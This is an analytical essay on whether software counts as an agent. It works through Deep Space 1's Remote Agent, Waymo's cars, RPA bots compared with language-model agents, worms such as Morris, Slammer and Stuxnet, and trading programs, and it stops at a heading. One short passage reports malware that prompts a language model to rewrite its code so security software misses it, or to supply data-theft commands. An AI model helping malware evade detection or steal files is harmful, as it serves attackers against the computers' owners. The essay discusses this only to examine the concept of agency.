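*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a test of the Remote Agent control software on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. To build confidence, the team intended to start with a 12-hour trial of a plan made on the ground, followed by six days of planning on board. The mission's managers worried that switching off the camera would affect its temperature, and they needed to limit the thrust to stay on course for an asteroid, so the six days were cut to two. Then an unrelated problem with the spacecraft used up much of the available time, and the team skipped the 12-hour trial. Because real faults might not occur during the test, the team fed the software false readings that imitated them, including a camera switch that would not turn off.

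The run began on the morning of 17 May. Almost immediately, the planner's search took a different path from the one in rehearsal, which alarmed the team. The spacecraft and the ground computer had different files listing the target asteroids, so the planner was solving a problem that nobody had rehearsed. It still produced a correct plan, and it later replanned around a stuck camera switch.

At about seven the next morning, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Two threads of the executive (sequences of instructions running side by side) were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard that should have kept the threads from interfering, so the outcome depended on which thread reached a certain point first. On the ground, the wrong thread had never got there first in thousands of runs. The spacecraft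 was in no danger, and the team stopped the experiment after meeting about 70% of its objectives.

They wrote a fix, designed a six-hour scenario to cover the other 30%, and tested both overnight. The managers accepted the new scenario but refused the fix because they thought it hadn't been tested enough. The scenario ran on 21 May. A lost message left the Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but this did no harm, and the team met the remaining objectives. The deadlock is weak evidence against letting software plan for itself, because the fault was in the code that carried out the plans, and a missing safeguard of that kind can also stop a program that makes no choices.

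### Was the Remote Agent different from an attitude controller?

Bernard and colleagues write that the Remote Agent's autonomous behaviour was "not qualitatively different" from that of ordinary fault protection or attitude control, the software that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way. They argue that in each case the spacecraft acts on its current state rather than on direct orders, and people can predict its behaviour within limits. The remark comes from a passage about risk, where they had reason to reassure future missions, but it is right that all three systems use feedback.

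It is much less convincing about discretion. Many different plans could have met the two goals, and the operators did not specify which one they wanted. The mission's staff were less comfortable with the planner than with the other components, so the team ran an identical copy on the ground to predict what the one in space would do. A PID controller needs no such copy, because its output can be worked out by hand. The team could not test every possibility, since a new plan might have to begin at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. They picked 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at or around them. They also admit that they were uncomfortable when the planner departed from its tested behaviour, and were surprised that their reaction mirrored the objections critics of autonomy had raised.

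This makes the Remote Agent the strongest case for agency in control software that did not use machine learning. Its operators gave it goals, and it worked out how to achieve them, even in situations they had not foreseen in detail. Its freedom still had narrow limits. Bernard told the trade journalist John McHale that it was not an artificial intelligence that could replace a human, and that NASA's managers were not ready to give a program complete control of such an expensive spacecraft. The spacecraft's conventional fault protection could also overrule the Remote Agent, although this much simpler software, like MCAS, had very little discretion. If the Remote Agent took too long to deal with a fault, the fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault itself.

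### Driverless cars

A car in city traffic faces more surprises than Deep Space 1 did. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The passenger chooses the destination, and the company sets the objective, roughly to get there safely and legally. The software chooses the route, lane, speed and when to pull out, and keeps revising these choices as other road users move.

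Much of this software is now learned. Neural networks identify objects from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), predict what other road users will do, and propose a path, which a separate layer checks. In late 2025 Waymo also described using a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to interpret rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. The newest cars are therefore not a pure example of the older kind of system, although their task is much the same as before.

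By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. At intersections, they had 15 such crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. The human figure was adjusted upward to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police, so it is less certain than its two decimal places imply. An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

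No engineer could have listed the right move for every junction, cyclist and double-parked van in 271 million miles of traffic. Given its low crash rate, the software must have found acceptable moves in a great many situations that nobody had specified, and usually good ones. The crash rate alone would not show discretion, since a tram on a fenced track might have an even lower one.

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed construction zones in 2026. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen such incidents. It updated the software and paused its freeway service (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The service later resumed, and on 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles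 that were deliberately holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

The clearest example of discretion in this record is the car's attempt to pass the police by briefly driving onto the shoulder. Its objective was the same as on any other trip, and nobody had instructed it to overtake. The software chose overtaking as a means of reaching the destination. Going around slow vehicles is often sensible, but here it was a dangerous mistake. A PID controller cannot make this sort of mistake because it never has a choice of means.

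### Feedback, discretion and adaptation compared

| System | Do its actions change what it senses? | How much does it settle while running? | Does it change its policy when its actions have new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | Yes | Nothing beyond what the formula dictates | No |
| Autopilot | Yes, while its sensors work | Very little, since others supply the targets and rules | No |
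| Remote Agent | Yes | A lot: which tasks, in what order, and which repairs | Only by replanning around faults that its model allows for |
| Waymo's cars | Yes | A lot, within a fixed objective | Not by themselves; the company changes the software |

Adaptation is the hardest of the three to judge. The PID controller's gains and formula stay the same when the weather turns cold, even though it seems to adapt. If somebody connected its valve to cold water, it would open the valve further as the liquid got colder. The thermostat whose heater cools the room fails in the same way, as would an autopilot with its controls connected backwards. Some industrial controllers do retune their own gains as conditions change, but they have no more choice of means than any other PID controller, so adaptation does not require discretion either.

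The Remote Agent would have done somewhat better than the valve controller. Its model allowed for a switch that was stuck on, stuck off or in an unknown condition, but not for one that was wired backwards. If a camera switch had been wired that way, the Remote Agent would probably have tried a few remedies, classed the switch as faulty and planned around it. Unlike the thermostat, it would have stopped relying on a command that no longer worked. But it could not have learned that "off" now meant "on", because only its programmers could change the model.

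Waymo's cars use learned models, whereas the Remote Agent used handwritten ones, but there is no sign in the cars' freeway record that they learn from their own mistakes on the road. After the June update, the company counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had not finished a remedy by the end of November and had temporarily removed the cars' ability to use freeways.

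## Is a scripted "software robot" an agent, and does calling it agentic change that?

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out scripted office tasks using the same screens and forms that a human clerk would. The "robot" is a program, usually called a bot, that clicks, copies and types. Unlike the Remote Agent or Waymo's cars, an RPA bot doesn't have to work out how to do its task, because a developer has already set out every step.

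Companies mostly use bots to move information between computer systems that aren't connected. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) gives the example of a new university employee, whose details staff have to enter separately in the systems for pay, pensions, teaching and finance because connecting them would be expensive. A bot can do this typing without changes to the systems. This suits work that is repetitive but not common enough to justify rebuilding the systems. People still handle rarer cases.

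### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a timber supplier emails a furniture maker an invoice for €1,230. An RPA bot might deal with it as follows:

1. The new email starts the bot. A timetable could do this instead, for example by running the bot every hour.
2. The bot opens the attachment and copies the supplier's name, the invoice number, the purchase order number and the total. If the invoice is a scan, character-recognition software first turns the picture into text, and the script then looks for the total beside the words "Total due".
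3. The bot finds the order in the purchasing system and applies its rules. The order must still be open, and the invoice may differ from the agreed price by at most 2%. The agreed price was €1,215, so the difference is about 1.2% and the invoice passes.
4. The bot logs in to the accounting system under its own user name, clicks "New invoice", types the values into the form and clicks "Save".
5. It copies the confirmation number into a log, marks the email as done and goes on to the next one.

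If the difference had been 3%, the bot would have put the invoice in an exception queue, a list of cases for a clerk to sort out. Technical failures end up there too. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes compliance software that retries a failed case after longer and longer waits, then moves it to a queue for a person. Each case has a unique key so that a retry doesn't process it twice. Without the key, a bot that lost its connection just after clicking "Save" might enter the timber invoice again, and the supplier would get €2,460.

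### A moved button and a missing field

RPA has a reputation for breaking easily. Whether a change to the screen breaks a script depends on how the script identifies the buttons and fields it uses. A script that clicks at fixed coordinates will miss a button that has moved, or click whatever has replaced it. A script that looks for a button labelled "Save" will find it anywhere on the page, but will fail if the software's makers rename it "Submit". *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents handle errors, is therefore too sweeping when it says that scripted bots have trouble if a button moves or a form field is renamed.

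In an industry exercise called the RPA Challenge, a bot has to copy a spreadsheet into a web form that rearranges its fields after every round. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) built a bot for the exercise with software from UiPath, one of the largest RPA vendors, and the bot succeeded in all ten attempts. A scripted bot can cope with a change that its developer foresaw. The exercise is well known for its moving fields, so a developer can write a script that doesn't depend on where they are.

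A missing field doesn't necessarily do much harm either. If the timber invoice has no purchase order number, a script with a rule for that case sends it to the exception queue. A script without such a rule typically waits for a while, then stops and reports an error.

It is worse when the script finds something else where the field should be. Suppose the supplier adds a "Total before tax" line above the "Total due" line. A bot that copies the first number after the word "Total" will enter the wrong amount and carry on. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with their bot, which downloaded mammogram and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. The site could display several frames at once, and the script took the largest, which was not always the report. Sometimes it read a frame that was still loading. The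 bot wrongly collected five documents before the developers traced the fault in its logs and corrected the script. Van der Aalst and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a bot could start making wrong decisions when its circumstances changed, and that people might not notice for some time.

### Attended and unattended bots

An attended bot works alongside an employee, who starts it with a command or an action in another program. A call-centre worker might press a key to have a bot collect a customer's records from three systems while the customer waits. An unattended bot starts by itself and runs until it has dealt with every case. A clerk still handles the exception queue, although the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Attended Automation Express Guide* claims that unattended bots remove human workers from the process entirely.

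An unattended bot's position can closely resemble an employee's. *Applying Robotic Process Automation to Monitor Business Processes in Hospital Information Systems* describes a bot at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital that ran on a dedicated computer in an IT office, with the same private network connection that staff use. The bot ran dozens of processes across 18 modules of the hospital's software to check how well they were performing. It started on a schedule or when a supervisor emailed it an order. The computer had a monitor, keyboard and mouse so that a manager could take over.

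### What the definitions allow

Van der Aalst and colleagues define robotic process automation (RPA) as an umbrella term for "tools that operate on the user interface of other computer systems" as a human would. They also quote an older definition from the research firm Gartner, which describes rule-following tools that apply "if, then, else" statements to structured data. Yet their editorial repeatedly refers to "RPA agents", and one of its closing questions is who is responsible when such an agent "misbehaves".

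The engineering association IEEE (2017) published a guide to the field's terms because the technology was too new to have common definitions. A literature review also called *Robotic Process Automation* (2020) quotes the guide's entry on RPA, which defines it as a "preconfigured software instance" that follows business rules and a "predefined activity choreography". The software achieves the "autonomous execution" of tasks in one or more unrelated systems, with "human exception management".

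A bot can be both "preconfigured" and "autonomous" because, like a washing machine, it can have autonomy with hardly any discretion. The industry had a say in the definition, since the vendors Automation Anywhere and Blue Prism were among the eight organisations that voted on the guide.

### Is the scripted bot an agent?

The argument for calling an unattended bot an agent is that it works on live systems with its own user account, and its actions have real effects. When the furniture maker's bot saves the invoice, the supplier gets paid. Such a bot also meets every part of Franklin and Graesser's definition except, perhaps, feedback.

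The case against calling the bot an agent is that every step is fixed and its output seldom changes what it senses next. Entering the timber invoice has no effect on the next invoice, which another supplier has already written. In this respect the bot resembles the payroll program.

The point about feedback is weaker than it looks, because although a bot gets very little feedback from one invoice to the next, it gets a lot while processing each one. When the bot clicks "Search", the screen changes, and the bot reads the result before it does anything else. Some bots also leave records that they consult later. The bot that Schulz and colleagues built took its list of patients from a spreadsheet and updated each patient's status there when it had finished. It also kept a history of its downloads so that it would not fetch the same report twice. Its actions on one run therefore partly determined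 what it found in those files on the next. An unattended bot of this kind probably satisfies Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, but that definition is broad enough to include a thermostat.

Its lack of discretion is a better reason to withhold the word "agent". The same bot had four ways of saving a report. It tried to download the file directly, then tried two other ways of getting it out of the page, and if those failed it converted the page itself into a PDF. The developers had chosen the methods, their order and the signal for moving from one to the next, though the bot might have seemed resourceful to someone watching. The Remote Agent, by contrast, had no such list and worked out its remedies from a model of the spacecraft.

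### From "robotic" to "agentic"

RPA vendors had often announced that their products were becoming intelligent. Van der Aalst and colleagues compare the excitement about RPA in 2018 to that about "straight through processing" in the 1990s, which promised office work without human involvement but suited only a few processes. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 2755 Standards to Bring Clarity and Objective Guidance*, hundreds of start-ups made "remarkable claims", and there was "something of a buyer-beware environment". By 2020 the literature used the terms "intelligent", "self-learning" and "cognitive" RPA. But according to *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020), the tools then on sale mostly ran on predefined rules and manual configuration rather than AI.

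In November 2023, the research paper *ProAgent* proposed "agentic process automation", in which a language model would write the workflow and also help run it. Vendors soon adopted the adjective. Automation Anywhere called itself "the global leader in enterprise Robotic Process Automation" when it joined the IEEE's terminology project, but now describes its field as agentic process automation. UiPath launched a platform for "agentic automation" in April 2025, and SS&C Blue Prism (formerly Blue Prism, renamed after a takeover) uses the same phrase.

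In June 2025, Gartner (2025) defined "agent washing" as the rebranding of existing products, such as chatbots, AI assistants and RPA, that lack substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real".

Outsiders can't check this analyst's estimate, because the announcement included neither a list of the 130 vendors nor the test they had passed. The estimate covered the whole market for agentic AI, so it doesn't show how many of the 130 were RPA vendors. It dates from the middle of 2025, and both the models and the products have changed a great deal since then. Gartner (2026) repeated the warning about agent washing in May 2026, this time for supply chain planning software.

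### What a language model changes

The software has changed as well as its name. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that users of RPA and workflow platforms build a process on screen from ready-made blocks, and that many established platforms now offer blocks that call a language model. The model might draft a reply to a customer, summarise a message or pass it to the right member of staff. The process still typically starts on an event or a schedule and then runs unattended.

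How much this matters depends on what the model does. Suppose the furniture maker uses one only to read invoices. The model could find the total even if the supplier calls it "Amount payable" and moves it to the top of the page. This would remove a common cause of failure, but the steps before and after would stay the same. The bot would also gain almost no discretion, because there is only one correct way to read the invoice.

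It would gain much more if the model chose the next step. When an invoice arrives without a purchase order number, the old script puts it in the exception queue. A model might search the supplier's open orders for one with a matching price, write to the supplier, or ask the colleague who bought the timber. Any of these could be acceptable, and the model would choose among them after the invoice arrived. But the company could limit the model to two options, "enter it" and "send it to a clerk", which would leave it little more freedom than the 2% rule does.

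A model can also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click and what to type, which AI companies call "computer use". TechTarget's *Compare AI agents vs RPA* notes that this overlaps somewhat with what RPA does. The user can describe the task in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a script that identifies each button. The model has some discretion over the clicks, but it may have none over the outcome if the task is to copy four values from one form to another.

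Other changes would affect only the name. If a vendor added a chat window for starting the old script, or renamed the program that schedules its bots an "agent orchestrator", the timber invoice would still go through the same steps.

Many systems that companies now call agentic appear to be part scripted workflow and part agent. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, distinguish agentic workflows from agentic systems by who or what determines the control flow (the order of the steps and the conditions for moving between them). In an agentic workflow, the designers fix the control flow and a model fills in some of the steps. In an agentic system, the model directs the control flow. They write that most enterprise deployments they observed were "workflows with agentic steps". They don't say how many deployments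 they looked at or how they found them, so this is an informed impression, not a survey result.

The same paper reports how a panel at a global bank scored ten agent platforms. UiPath's, the only one that grew out of RPA, received 41.4 points out of 90, against 69.2 for the winner, and only 4 out of 10 for planning and reasoning. These scores are weak evidence of agent washing. CrewAI, which began as a framework for building teams of agents, scored about the same overall (41.6), and the panel was judging vendors' demonstrations. Its scores for nine supposedly separate qualities also rose and fell together so closely that Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score.

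### Scripts and language models on the same tasks

Průcha and colleagues compared UiPath's software with an early Anthropic computer-use tool, running Claude Sonnet 4, on three standard exercises. They ran each exercise ten times with each technology, except that they tried Anthropic's tool only once on the form with moving fields.

| Task | Script: average time | Script: successes | Model: average time | Model: successes | Time to build the script | Time to write the prompt |
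|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a form with moving fields | 140 s | 10 of 10 | – | 0 of 1 | 40 min | – |
| Watch a share price and report a fall below $70 | 54 s | 10 of 10 | 110 s | 9 of 10 | 38 min | 10 min |
| Copy the details of four invoices into a file | 20 s | 10 of 10 | 203 s | 6 of 10 | 240 min | 15 min |

The script was faster on both tasks that the model finished. It was probably more reliable too, although with so few runs the difference in successes is not statistically significant on either task. Across both tasks combined, the script succeeded in all 20 runs and the model in 15 of 20, a difference that would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. The model failed the first task because the tool kept freezing, but it consistently found the right fields even when they moved.

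The model's advantage was in preparation time, but the table exaggerates it. The four hours for the invoice script included an hour learning to use character recognition and another correcting a formatting mistake. One developer built each script once, so a more experienced developer might have narrowed the gap considerably. Even so, a company might reasonably prefer 15 minutes of writing to several hours of development for a task that comes up twice a year. A run of the invoice task cost about $0.28, and Průcha and colleagues suggest that the model could suit small, infrequent jobs, which are the rarer cases that van der Aalst and colleagues left to people.

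The model also had less freedom in this test than the word "agent" suggests. Průcha and colleagues began with simple requests, but the tool froze so often that they switched to complete instructions. For the share price, they told the model to open the browser, go to the page, click "Select", pick the company and report when the price fell below 70. These instructions amounted to a script in plain English, which left the model mostly to find things on the screen. It also made a few unwanted choices, such as opening an office program it didn't need, especially in the invoice task, and this usually made the run fail.

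Schulz and colleagues made a similar comparison in a working medical setting. Their script and their agent, which ran on the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, each collected reports for the same 69 patients, then repeated the task a week later. Over the two rounds, each had to decide 456 times whether to collect a document.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Documents wrongly collected | 5 | 11 |
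| Correct decisions | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Average time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed all five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and the instructions were the same. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the difference. (They also state that both systems collected every expected report for every registered patient, which is hard to square with the five that the agent missed.)

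Schulz and colleagues' agent was itself a workflow with agentic steps. Fixed code took it from one patient to the next, filtered the reports by date and keyword, saved the files and checked for duplicates. The model had to navigate the website and call these tools at the right moment, and the researchers instructed it in the prompt not to extract reports any other way. They got better results by removing some of the agent's discretion, and they recommend this design because it makes the agent's task less ambiguous and uses less of the model's time.

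Neither comparison shows what the best models could do in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Flash-lite was a cheap model even when it was new. The differences in speed and cost may last longer than the differences in accuracy, because a model that examines every screen does far more computing than a script that clicks a known button.

### The three questions for the old bot and the rebuilt one

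| System | Do its actions change what it senses? | How much does it settle while running? | Does it change its policy when its actions have new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Yes within a task; little from one task to the next | Almost nothing | No |
| Scripted bot with a model that reads documents | The same | Very little, since the steps are still fixed | No |
| Bot whose model chooses the steps | Yes, and more widely if it can write to people and read their replies | Anything from a choice of two options to the whole method | Possibly within a task; not normally from one task to the next |

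Suppose a faulty update makes the accounting software's "Save" button delete the invoice. The scripted bot clicks "Save" and the timber invoice disappears. If the developer included a check for the confirmation number, the bot reports an error and puts the invoice in the exception queue, but then does the same with the next invoice. Without the check, it deletes invoices all night. Adding a model that only reads documents would not change this, because the model has no part in what happens after the click.

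A model that operates the screen might detect that the invoice had gone and look for another way to save it, but neither group of researchers tested this. The form with moving fields changed where things were but not what they did, and the laboratory's website kept the same layout throughout. A model might also lose any solution it found. In the system that Schulz and colleagues built, the model received a new set of instructions for each patient, and the history file recorded which reports it had collected but not how the website worked. If a button on that site had changed its function, the model might have had to work this out again for every patient.

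## Is self-spreading malware an autonomous agent?

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without an operator's help. Its author usually can't switch it off, whereas a company can switch off an office bot that starts deleting invoices. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) distinguishes a worm from a virus, which attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Researchers at Xerox built the first programs to be called worms, and those did useful work. Most later worms have been malware, software that runs on people's computers without their permission, usually to do harm.

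Malware is the clearest case of software acting beyond its maker's control, but that doesn't make it the clearest case of agency. Three well-known worms differ greatly in how much they determined while running, and the one that spread fastest determined the least.

### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how poor computer network security was. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his later criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention or disrupting normal work. He released it on 2 November from a computer at MIT.

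Each copy of the worm gathered information about the other machines it could reach and had four ways of getting into them, including guessing passwords. It also checked whether a machine already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. If the machine answered "yes", the worm normally didn't copy itself there. But Morris expected other programmers to make their computers falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

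This rule did so much harm because the worm returned to the same machines far more often than Morris had estimated. A machine that answered "yes" 14 times would have gained two extra copies, and shutting it down, which people typically did every week or two, would have removed them. After 700 such answers, it would have had 100 extra copies, each looking for more machines to infect. Computers around the country slowed to a standstill or crashed.

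When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message telling other programmers how to kill the worm. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the worm had destroyed no files and that most sites had removed it within two days. Press accounts said that it infected about 6,000 computers, but that figure reportedly came from applying MIT's estimated infection rate of 10% to every site. A Harvard researcher who questioned users across the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

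### Slammer: a large effect from almost no decisions

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how each copy picked an internet address at random, sent a copy of itself there, and picked another address without waiting for a reply. The worm did not look for promising targets or avoid machines it had already infected.

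The spread of such a worm follows the logistic equation, which also describes some epidemics:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=K\,a\,(1-a).$$

Here $a$ is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and $K$ is the initial rate at which each copy infects new machines. Growth is almost exponential while $a$ is small. It slows as $1-a$ shrinks, because more copies go to machines that are already infected.

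Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. This makes $K$ equal to $\ln 2/8.5$, or about 0.082 per second, so each copy infected a new machine roughly every 12 seconds. They counted about 75,000 infected machines. If the worm started on one of $N=75{,}000$ vulnerable machines and nothing got in its way, the solution is

$$a(t)=\frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-Kt}},$$

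which gives the following course:

| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 130 | 0.2% |
| 2 min | 14,400 | 19% |
| 2 min 18 s | 38,000 | 51% |
| 2 min 45 s | 67,700 | 90% |
| 3 min | 72,700 | 97% |

The true number of infected machines was probably higher, since the researchers could not observe them all, but this makes little difference to the timing. If twice as many machines had been vulnerable and the growth rate had been the same, the worm would have needed only one more doubling, or 8.5 seconds, to infect the same share of them.

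The early spread fitted the equation very well, but then the copies began to compete for bandwidth, and some networks failed under the load. At first each copy sent itself to about 4,000 addresses a second. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the measured peak was about 55 million. The worm still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

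None of this required intelligence. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses of the kind Slammer used, so at least one in 57,000 led to a vulnerable machine. A program making 4,000 random attempts a second would find one about every 14 seconds, close to the 12 seconds that the doubling time implies. Slammer's author made mistakes in the random-number generator, so a single copy could never reach large parts of the internet. No copy could detect this, but it made little difference to the spread because other copies started from different numbers and covered the rest.

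Slammer contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but it contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it also disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption came from infected machines flooding their own networks. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

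### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was much more selective about where it did damage. Its makers built it to sabotage a particular industrial system, probably in Iran, by changing the instructions in the small computers that control machinery. In an analysis published in February 2011, the security company Symantec traced the earliest known version to June 2009.

Stuxnet spread through local networks and on removable drives such as USB sticks. It looked for computers with the software that engineers use to program the industrial controllers it targeted, and checked whether the equipment matched a specific description. If it did, Stuxnet changed the controllers' instructions and hid the changes from the people running the plant.

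Its operators kept some control. Infected machines with internet access contacted a server through which the operators could send new code, and copies on the same local network passed updates to one another. But the computer the operators most needed to reach was probably offline. Symantec infers that this was why the makers put everything needed for the sabotage inside the worm, so that it could detect its target and act without any contact with them.

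By late September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 machines, some 60% of them in Iran. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, and regarded the spread beyond the target as collateral damage. The makers had included some limits, such as having the worm delete itself from a USB stick after infecting three machines from it. In August, Symantec stopped seeing new infections in Iran, most likely because the country had blocked connections to the control server. If so, the block cut the operators off from those copies but did not stop the copies from spreading.

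Stuxnet's check of its target resembles the office bot's 2% rule for invoices. The check gave Stuxnet a great deal of autonomy but very little discretion, because people had chosen the target and described it in advance, and the program only had to recognise it.

### Loss of control is not agency

A program can be impossible to stop without being an agent, just as a lorry whose handbrake fails can roll down a hill and do enormous damage without being one. Within minutes nobody could have stopped Slammer, yet it had no choices to make. The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 planned its own activities, but people on the ground could stop it, and did. Franklin and Graesser remark that some mobile agents on the internet may be "beyond calling back", but they do not make this part of their definition. Whether someone can stop a program, including runaway trading software, depends on the network, the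 number of copies and how quickly people respond, as well as on the program itself.

Losing control of the worm did not free Morris from responsibility either. He argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage. The Second Circuit held that the government had to prove only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, and it upheld his conviction without needing to decide whether the worm was an agent.

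### Are viruses agents, or even alive?

Franklin and Graesser count computer viruses among software agents, and most self-spreading programs probably meet their definition. The Morris worm ran continuously, examined its surroundings and pursued an aim its author had given it. By copying itself, it also changed what later copies detected.

Slammer, the fastest worm of its time, does not fit Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent so well, and a thermostat fits it better. Slammer read the computer's clock once, to get a starting point for its random numbers, and after that it sensed practically nothing. Its copies slowed one another down by crowding the network, but none of them detected the crowding or responded to it.

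Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, asks whether viruses are alive, and says that many of the same points may apply to worms. He compares viruses with a list of nine properties of living things, and they fit several well. A virus carries a description of itself, multiplies, changes its surroundings and often copes with disk errors or a lack of storage. Some viruses also compete with each other, as animals do. For example, DenZuk seeks out copies of another virus, Brain, and overwrites them.

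Computer viruses meet two of the criteria for life, metabolism and evolution, only poorly. The computer supplies the energy, and would use as much running a game. New varieties appear because programmers write them. Some viruses alter their own code from copy to copy, but this changes only how they appear to security software, and a programmer designed the method. Spafford concludes that viruses are not alive.

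Being alive is different from being an agent, as the thermostat shows, but two of Spafford's arguments apply to both. One is that a virus does not reproduce itself, because the computer does the work. He compares the virus to the blueprints for a photocopier, which do not build anything, even if somebody uses them to make a photocopier that then copies the blueprints. This is a good reason not to call a file on a disk an agent, but a poor reason to exclude a running program, because the Remote Agent's planner was also code that a computer ran.

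He also argues that every clever behaviour in a virus came from its programmer. This does not disqualify a virus as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but it matters for whether viruses adapt. If they get round new defences only because people rewrite them, the people are doing the adapting.

A sceptic could also say that copying is merely an effect of what a worm does, and is no more its goal than reaching the ground is a stone's. Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test that can be used to check this, by considering whether the worm would act differently if sending out copies stopped producing infections. Slammer would not. It kept sending copies after infecting nearly every vulnerable machine, although Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped and stayed hidden.

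The sceptic has a weaker case against the Morris worm. It had four methods of getting into a machine and could try another if one failed. All four led to a new copy, which partly meets Bennett's condition that a goal should unite behaviours with different mechanisms. But copying was a goal of the worm only in the thin sense that 20 degrees is a goal of a thermostat. Morris had chosen all four methods, and the worm could not develop new ones. It also kept to the one-in-seven rule while the extra copies brought down the machines it needed.

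### Malware that consults a language model

In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported finding malware that sent requests to a language model while running. One experimental program prompted a model to rewrite its own code so that security software would be less likely to recognise it. Another, which hackers had used against Ukraine, prompted a model for commands to collect information and files from the infected computer.

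Using a model to rewrite the malware's code to avoid recognition adds little to what the self-altering viruses of the 1990s did, if the program's behavior stays the same. Asking the model for commands is a bigger change, because the program's author no longer chooses each one in advance. But if the author has written the request and the program simply carries out the reply, the model is filling in one step of a script, as it does in many office bots that companies call agentic. The classification would change if the model chose what to do next, received the result and tried something else. Such malware would have far more discretion than Stuxnet. It might also be easier to stop, since a company hosting the model could block the malware's requests, unless the model ran on the infected machine itself.

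### The worms compared

| System | Do its actions change what it senses? | How much does it settle while running? | Does it change its policy when its actions have new effects? | What could its author still control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes, through its check for existing copies | A little: which machines to try and which of four ways in works | No | Almost nothing; the warning came too late |
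| Slammer | Practically not at all | Nothing beyond random addresses | No | Nothing in practice |
| Stuxnet | Yes, for example by counting infections from a USB stick | A little: whether the target matches a fixed description | No, unless its operators send new code | Copies that could receive updates |
| Malware that asks a model for commands | Yes, if the results go back to the model | From one command to the whole method | Possibly, within a single run | Depends on its access to the model and to its operators |

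Whether Stuxnet could adapt depends on whether its operators count as part of the system. With them included, it could, because they could have responded to a new defence by sending out an updated version. A copy on an offline computer could adapt only if an update reached it through another infected machine. Otherwise it would have kept following its old instructions, even if the plant's engineers had changed the equipment so that those instructions no longer did any damage.

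## Are trading algorithms agents?

A company can usually switch off its own trading software, which nobody could do with the Slammer worm. Even so, on 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital needed 45 minutes to stop a faulty program, and lost more than $460 million. Two years earlier, according to US regulators, an automated sale of futures helped cause a crash in which the Dow Jones share index fell about 1,000 points in under five minutes. Neither program had much discretion. Among trading programs, those that learn their own strategies have the best claim to be agents, and the main evidence about them comes from simulations.

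### Three kinds of program

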